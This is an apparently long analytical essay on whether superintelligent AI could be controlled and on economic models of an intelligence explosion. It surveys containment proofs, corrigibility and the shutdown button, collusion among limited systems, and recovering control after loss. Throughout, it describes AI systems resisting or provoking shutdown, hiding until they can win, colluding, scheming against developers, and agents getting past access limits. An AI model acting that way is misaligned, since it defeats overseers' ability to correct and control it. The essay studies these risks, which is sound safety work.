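### The argument from computability

Another argument applies whatever the AI's motives. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues that containment is impossible even if people can state exactly what counts as harm. It starts from the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will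 stop, and then does the opposite.

The proof about harm takes four steps:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
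4. The harm checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. This would require a checker that always predicts correctly whether a program would do harm. Rice's theorem, a more general result, rules out a perfect checker for any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

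The proof is correct, but it is about all possible programs, and people need to control only the ones they run. The paper's example of busy beavers shows the difference. These are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify them all. In 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 of the candidates with five internal states would stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

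The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the checker to let every harmless program run. Computability theory does not rule out a more cautious checker that approves only programs that come with a proof of safety. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes building AI from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. If a network always finishes its calculation and takes inputs of a fixed size, someone could in principle check it on every input. Inputs of only 1,000 bits would require about 10³⁰¹ checks, so the paper suggests a filter instead, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe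 default. The hard part is writing the judge, because it has to recognize harm. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also warns that running a checkable model in a loop, as agents do, can lose the guarantee, because the judge approved only single outputs and a long series of them might add up to something harmful. A hard limit on the number of steps would restore the guarantee that the system stops.

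In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can verify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Having a second general AI supervise the first doesn't help, because verifying the supervisor runs into the same limit. The proof rules out only a method that works in every case, so a developer could still refuse any modification that comes without a proof of safety, but this would slow progress and forgo some improvements.

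Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such a restricted system could help with problems like epidemics or poverty. They may be right, but this is a practical judgement that the theorem does not settle. Even without the theorem, the practical obstacles are serious, because today's neural networks don't consist of proven parts and nobody can write down a complete definition of harm.

### Systems made to accept correction

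Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it even when they gave it the wrong aims. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 with the example of a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not stop people from pressing it or make them press it, and should build the same behaviour into any agent it creates.

An agent that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown is surprisingly hard to specify, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*. Suppose an agent earns points for its task until someone presses its shutdown button, and for shutting down cleanly after that. If it expects 10 points from the task and 6 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the scores are reversed, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. The designer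 can rescale the scores so that both are worth 10, but if a setback then lowers the task's expected score to 7, the agent again has a reason to get the button pressed. MIRI's workshops on the problem produced no really good solution.

A different approach is to make the agent unsure of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents generally have a reason to avoid human override, and treats this approach as the strongest reply to that argument. It draws on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent knows that its goal comes from people. Say the agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting people veto the plan first is worth 6 if they always judge correctly, so the agent has a reason to keep the veto.

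That reason to defer gets weaker as the agent becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 99% confident and people judge wrongly one time in ten, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring only about 8.9. A superintelligence would often be very confident and often think people are mistaken. Uncertainty would then give it the least reason to defer when people most need it to, because its confidence could itself be a mistake.

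Other proposals are meant to work however certain the agent is. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that compare only outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, so that they would never give anything up to run for longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can make agents perform worse, and that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It offers a method for converting any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe arguably should encourage people to turn it off.

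*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that the chance of a violation stays within a bound, even for agents that create other agents, provided that the agents have learned their safety values to within a small error and plan almost optimally. Developers can't yet check whether a trained system has learned such values. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that it never competes with another goal. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that he had seen essentially no experimental work on the idea.

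Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can produce lasting corrigibility. They call corrigibility "anti-natural", because the skill that lets a system get round obstacles in a hard problem also lets it get round its overseers. They also expect training to instil habits that only look like corrigibility and would break down in a more capable system. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful, and thinks training that rewards deference could make corrigibility self-sustaining, much like Redwood's basin. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is also more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds to turn down power.

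In all of these proposals, a corrigible superintelligence accepts limits that it could overcome, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds paradoxical. If its corrigibility fails, only a safeguard that doesn't depend on its willingness could still hold it back.

### Many limited systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could have superintelligent abilities without building a single superintelligent agent. They would use many separate services, each with a bounded task, a fixed budget of time and computing power, and only the information the task requires. One system might propose designs for a bridge, several others would look for flaws, and people would choose among the designs. The systems could also do AI research this way, improving the services without any one system having an open-ended goal.

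The systems could collude, but Drexler thinks developers can make this difficult by using systems with different designs, training and information, wiping their memories between tasks, and rewarding them for exposing each other's faults. Every relevant system would then have to join the conspiracy, and each would have to recognize the others as partners without being able to ask them safely.

Two things could undermine Drexler's plan. First, customers want agents that pursue long projects by themselves, and a developer can make such an agent by linking bounded services into the loop that Melo and colleagues warn about. Second, very capable systems might find ways to trust each other that people lack. Bostrom mentions that agents able to change their goals openly could do so to enforce deals among themselves. The plan therefore works best while people still decide how the systems are connected,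 which is a reason for people to settle those connections before the systems can renegotiate them.

### Access and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that intelligence brings power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that an AI system has only as much of it as people grant. Companies already limit what powerful machines and employees can do, using audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and rules that give each user the least access a job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to demand that AI be shown to work reliably in minor roles before it gets important ones, and they expect much of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also doubt that AI could greatly outperform trained people who use ordinary tools at persuasion or at forecasting world events.

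This argument corrects the chess comparison and gives people ways to keep control that don't require out-arguing a superintelligence. A prison guard can keep a cleverer prisoner locked up, but the guard doesn't let the prisoner design the locks, whereas AI companies let AI write most of their code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also got past limits on their access, though they were far less capable than a superintelligence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about persuasion, a superintelligence could also persuade the people who grant access to give it more.

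Institutions would also have to restrain whoever directs the AI. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not the AI goes rogue.

### Whether people could regain control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loss of control to a superintelligence from other AI disasters because it could be permanent. The paper says humanity could probably survive the others, such as wars, engineered diseases and economic collapse. Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could solve alignment by trial and error if they could start again after each failure, but they expect only one attempt, as the AI researcher Steven Adler notes in a review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

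The argument about motives implies that a loss of control would be permanent. An AI system that has gained control and wants to keep its goals would also want to stop people from regaining control, including by stopping them from building a rival AI. But this assumes that the system is very capable and independent of people, and control could fail before a system reaches that point.

An AI system that still needs people to run power stations and make chips is vulnerable, because people could cut off its supplies if they agreed to act together and could live without its services. They would also have to find every copy, because one that survived could spread again. Well-aligned AI systems of similar ability would help a great deal, if people still had some and could tell which ones were well aligned. Most of what people would need has to exist beforehand, including records of where the chips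 are, manual ways to run essential services, and somebody with the authority to order a shutdown.

To regain control, people would also have to know that they had lost it. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself either indispensable or undetectable until it can win, in which case it would seem to be working well during the period when recovery is easiest. Once the system could run its own factories and defend them, I see no realistic way for people to take control back by force. They would have to rely on the system choosing to return control, and it could usually take it away again.

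### Keeping the power to decide and being well served

People might lose the ability to direct AI systems and still live very well. Chin and colleagues argue that people value control mainly as a way to get what they want, such as food, shelter and good company, and that they might keep getting these things without direct control over AI. A benevolent superintelligence could perhaps run hospitals and farms better than any government. People would not have control in that case, but they would not have lost it in the strict sense, because nothing would happen against their wishes.

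People who can't direct the AI systems that serve them can revise their goals only as far as the systems cooperate. MIRI notes that after cars replaced horses, the horses' survival came to depend on how much people cared about them. People without control would likewise depend on the good will of AI systems and of every successor those systems built. They might not notice a disagreement, since systems that are very good at persuasion could change what people want.

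People can also lose the real power to decide while formally keeping it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* expects human decision-making to give way gradually as AI's better performance becomes obvious in one field after another. An official who may overrule an AI system but has approved its last thousand recommendations probably no longer knows enough to overrule it well, and economic dependence on AI would make refusal even harder. To keep real power to decide, people would sometimes have to use it and accept that some decisions would be worse. They could still hand over more authority later if the systems earned their trust, but they might be unable to reverse a mistaken handover.

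## Economic models of whether AI research can speed itself up

Good's argument works only if each improvement helps enough in finding the next one to offset the next one being harder to find. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, where a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if the average is below one. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down.

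Yudkowsky described what a "fizzle" and an explosion of intelligence might look like, but he had no equation to predict which would happen and asked others to work on one. Most later work adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for how research produces growth.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software. A common way to measure it is by how little computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, A has tripled. Let E be the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues write the speed at which software improves as

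dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. With a fixed staff, this rate falls as software improves, halving every time A doubles if β is 1. A field can keep a steady growth rate only by adding researchers, as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have had to do.

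If AI systems do all the research and software comes to need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

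The step from A to E is exact only if all progress makes AI cheaper to run. If progress makes AI smarter instead, the model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the number rises in proportion to A, and admit that this is questionable. For the opposite case, where there are more copies but they are no smarter, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably make little difference to the world.

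### A workforce of millions and a tenfold speed-up

The automated workforce would be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with the tenfold error that Chan and colleagues allow either way. This assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power as today's systems, and a company would have to stop serving customers to run the full number.

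Chan and colleagues then work out how quickly progress could speed up. They average the estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the two is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is about how long software alone now takes to double training efficiency. The growth rate passes ten times its starting value during the ninth doubling, and nine doublings take

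4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of the speed-up comes late. At today's pace the nine doublings would take about 40 months. The model shortens this by a factor of only about 2.4 overall, but the ninth doubling takes two weeks. If the calculation continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19 months, but Chan and colleagues say that the model breaks down in this limit.

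The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's speed even though millions of new researchers would presumably shorten the first doubling too. But the λ of 1.40 is suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the data can still be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, though not either value separately. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

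### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill measured effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers, and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead uses the growth in laboratory staff, and measures progress mainly by how much less computing power AI needs to answer a set of hard science questions equally well.

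Tadepalli also collects earlier results, including two from the research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and a 2024 estimate of the returns in computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
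| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Several kinds of software | not given | 1–4 | Forethought |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's range is 0.38 to 2.71. Nearly all the ranges include values both above and below 1. The one range entirely above 1, for language models, comes from counting papers in natural language processing and deep learning. Ho and Whitfill don't much trust that measure because it leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from computer vision. They also tried measuring effort directly at OpenAI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff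 about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled. With a weight of two thirds on computing power, that gives an r of about 0.96.

These estimates may be too high. The data come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from having more chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains at large scale than at small scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if training compute grows to match it. Capabilities would then stall on a fixed stock of chips, however good the algorithms became. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, developers would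 have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of the chips they already have.

The estimates may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, including better ways for it to use tools. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies, so counting it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r. And one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case smarter AI adds more to research than the equation allows.

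Whatever its starting value, r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Running out of experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software-driven explosion the number of chips is fixed. Millions of automated researchers would therefore have to share the computing power that thousands of people use now. How much this would slow them down depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

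*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024 to study how well computing power can replace staff. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If it is a good replacement for staff, the companies should have bought much more of it per employee. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output.

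Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. They then allowed for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments, by counting how many experiments near the size of the best current models each company could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would be worthless without extra experiments. A software-driven explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed human staff could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

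These results rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year, and on some rough assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant across years, and they warn that it could make the near-zero result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio.

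If experiments do have to grow with the models, more efficient software won't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full-sized training runs by the same proportion. Researchers would also have to keep getting better at predicting full-sized results from small tests. A single improvement wouldn't be enough, because if they could always predict a full-sized result from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests, but that number would then stay fixed. Chan and colleagues think continual improvement is plausible, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

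The truth may well be somewhere between these two results. One intermediate assumption is that extra labour always helps, but computing power accounts for two thirds of research output, roughly its share of research spending at OpenAI. Doubling the automated workforce without adding chips would then raise research output by only about 26%, whereas doubling both would double it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this assumption divides every estimate of r by three. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63, which is too low to sustain an intelligence explosion.

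But a bottleneck that prevents endless acceleration can still allow progress to speed up a lot. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought essay, uses a common economic formula and assumes that labour and computing power are moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that assumption, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so a year's worth would take about 12 days. In this case, economists who say that computing power would prevent an explosion and AI researchers who fear years of progress in a few months could both be right.

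### Running out of data

AI systems have learned mostly from human-written text, and Chan and colleagues expect that by 2028 the supply will be growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may also be unable to produce useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Developers have partly overcome these limits in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, but in biology a model may have to wait for laboratory experiments.

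Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. If so, the growth equation describes the wrong thing, and a fixed team of clever programmers would achieve less than it predicts. AI could still improve itself, since AI systems can also filter text, invent practice problems and check answers. Cunningham and colleagues think developers can probably gain from better filtering only once, but that practice environments may be easier to keep producing, with help from AI. Ho and Whitfill want controlled experiments that vary algorithms and data separately, because published papers usually change both.

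### Tasks that resist automation

The equation for r assumes full automation. Before then, people still do some of the work and can slow the rest. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on research in any field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

Tadepalli's model quantifies this and separates two kinds of progress that the standard equation combines. AI becomes more efficient when the same chips get more work done on tasks it can already do, and more capable when it takes over tasks that only people could do before. The standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one, so enough first-year students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model does not allow this. If only efficiency improves, research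 eventually has to wait for people to finish their share of the tasks, and if only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread more thinly over more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

The share of tasks that people still do limits how fast research can go, however much AI labour there is. If people do a tenth of the tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for less on another, research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. The limit is the same whatever the reason people keep the tasks, so a company that kept human review of important experiments would also slow the explosion, though only slightly if review were a small part of the work.

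On recent trends, AI would take over tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On the same scale as r, capability has a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while efficiency has the return of 1.07 shown in the table. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli cautions that this is not a 49% chance of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect published estimates and the model leaves out experiment compute. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, and learning its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Current estimates of that rate differ by a factor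 of ten.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a larger system, in which research in one industry helps research in others and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result if AI takes them over fast enough. Chan and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since nobody has data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

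Acceleration is more likely in the wider system because the number of chips can grow. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. Chip production, the loop rated most likely to sustain acceleration, is also the slowest, so it would give people the most time.

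### Training runs and work that has to wait its turn

Some research takes a certain amount of time no matter who does it. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months, so developers would soon have to make large improvements without training a new model from scratch, or train much faster.

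Developers may be able to avoid some of the delay from training new models. They can improve a finished model repeatedly, and more efficient methods reach a given level of ability with less training. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to build a more capable model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either method can go. The delay would matter mainly because it lengthens the generation time (the time for one cycle of AI improving AI research), which affects the speed of an intelligence explosion more than whether one happens.

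A similar problem affects research that has to happen in sequence. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. It also argues that automated research would probably still produce an explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that a model with such a limit is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

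### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Most of these models describe a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is now. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, don't grow. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the case where capabilities become infinite in finite time.

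Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in capability from more efficient software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points.
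- The gain in research effort from more capable AI. There is almost no direct evidence for this number, so they work out how large it would have to be.

If the return to research is 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles. Those 4.5 points of capability must therefore be equivalent to a doubling of research effort, or about 15% per point, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

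The best available comparison gives a gain of about 9% per point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Code agent together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure should be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimate the gain, and because labour is only one input to research.

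They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the feedback is getting stronger. I would put less weight on the gap between 9% and 15%. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and each point probably adds more to productivity with recent models than it did with early ones. If the first eight points had made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight would have had to add about 15% each to reach a factor of four. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with the same growth in effort, the threshold would be about 7%, and the feedback would already exceed it. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Counting that as research effort would lower the return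 to research and raise the threshold. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Passing the test might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and AI could reduce it no further. A METR experiment suggests that agents may run out of easy improvements quickly. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they made gains at first but little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People's progress slowed much less as spending on them rose. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case in which progress accelerates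 in the narrow skills that AI research needs but is much slower in the broad skills that matter to the economy.

### What the models cannot settle

Software can still improve dramatically when r is below 1. Suppose a vast automated workforce immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so r is 0.8. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 7% longer than the last. Even so, the first ten doublings take a little over six months, compared with almost four years at today's pace. The acceleration fades as the theory predicts, but only after software has become a thousand times better. For people trying to keep control, the size of the first jump could matter more than whether r is above 1, and none of the estimates of r measures it.

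Economists have tested the underlying equation on economies that grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over within a few years, and at such speeds the equation might predict too much progress or too little. Better data on past progress would narrow the estimates of r but wouldn't show whether the equation holds at those speeds. Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much each group discovers, though a full-scale test would cost as much as training a leading model.

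The equation also assumes that all research labour honestly serves the developer's goals. A scheming system that held back its best ideas, or worked on a successor loyal to itself, would count in E like any other researcher. So even a precise value of r would only help people judge how much time they might have, not whether to trust the automated researchers.

If r is close to 1, a fairly small intervention could prevent a software-driven explosion. In Tadepalli's model, a limit on efficiency progress that lowered the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough, however fast capability improved. If the true value is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the cut would have to be about 47%. A regulator would need to know which figure is closer to the truth, but companies hold much of the relevant data, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI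 labour.

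## Models of how fast it would go and how much warning there would be

In the worked example with r at about 1.4, infinitely many doublings of software quality fit into 19 months. This happens because the growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every improvement went straight back into research. But a better AI system helps only after it has been trained, tested and put to work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay, the generation time, largely determines the shape of an intelligence explosion. The shape matters for control because it affects how long people have to act at each stage and whether they could recognize the acceleration in time.

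### Fixed and shrinking generation times

Some growth curves reach infinity on a fixed date. Ord proves that a loop made of separate generations can do this only if capability grows without limit over successive generations and the generation times add up to a finite total. If every generation takes at least a day, only a finite number fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. If generation times shrink towards zero fast enough, infinitely many generations fit in, and even a small fixed gain from each is enough for capability to reach infinity.

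In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers take over the work of improving the chips they run on. If chip speed had been doubling every two years, their first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete within four years.

In the following examples, the first generation always takes six months.

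| How the generation time changes | Months for 10 generations | Months for 100 generations | Infinitely many by a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months | 60 | 600 | No |
| 6 months divided by the generation's number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 ...) | 18 | 31 | No |
| Gets 10% shorter each time | 39 | 60 | Yes, after 60 months |
| Halves each time | 12 | 12 | Yes, after 12 months |
| Halves each time until it reaches two weeks | 14 | 55 | No |

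The last row is closest to what Ord expects, because some part of the work will probably always take a minimum amount of time. Some feedback loops are very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better tools are a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months to pay off, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

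Capability can grow extremely fast even if it never becomes infinite. If every generation took six months and squared a capability score that began at 2, the score would pass four billion in two and a half years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a fixed delay into the growth equation and also found that capability never becomes infinite. But with a delay of three months and r at about 1.4, the number of times software has doubled would itself eventually double about every 6.4 months. Software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better about six months later. Their proof assumes that the delay applies to all AI labour, with no faster route for improvements.

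### Four phases

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases but gives no dates for them. To see what people could do in each phase, suppose the generation time starts at six months and falls by a fifth with each generation until it reaches two weeks.

At first, AI improves exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. People have time to pass laws, train inspectors, agree on who may order a halt, and test each system thoroughly before the next arrives.

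In the second phase, AI takes over more of the research and the pace rises. In the example, this phase lasts 12 generations, or about 28 months. The first six generations take 22 months and the last six take less than six months, so most of the time for deliberation comes early. After that, people would mostly have to rely on measures already prepared. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches set levels.

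The third phase is fast but steady, because the generation time has stopped falling. With a new generation every two weeks, a three-month safety study would describe a system about six generations old. People would have to leave routine checks to AI, though they might still decide whether the whole process should continue.

Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. People would again have years to study a system, if they could still correct it. Ord warns against assuming that this ceiling would be the limit of intelligence itself, since a shortage of training data or the limits of neural networks could stop progress much earlier. People would be in a far better position if AI levelled off only slightly above human experts.

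### Why capability scores can mislead

Whether someone watching for an intelligence explosion sees one can depend on what they measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

Another problem with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, is that it can shoot up to infinity while reliability improves at a steady rate. Ord compares it to the average time between failures, a common measure in engineering. Suppose the chance that an AI makes a mistake in an hour's work falls by one percentage point a month, from 10% to zero. The average time between mistakes is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine months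 and infinite after ten. This looks like a singularity on a graph, even though reliability on one kind of task has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%. The system might still be uncreative, or slow to learn anything new.

Tests can also fail to show an acceleration, because they can't measure further progress once AI gets the top score. The longest of METR's tasks take humans only about 16 hours in the version that Ord discusses.

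Even with a perfect scale, we could not tell whether growth was heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. In the table's second row, the tenth generation takes 6/10 of a month. If it took 6/10^1.01 months instead, and every other generation changed in the same way, the first ten together would take only about five days less. Yet the altered series would reach infinity after about 50 years, while the original never would. No measurement of AI progress is nearly precise enough to tell the two apart.

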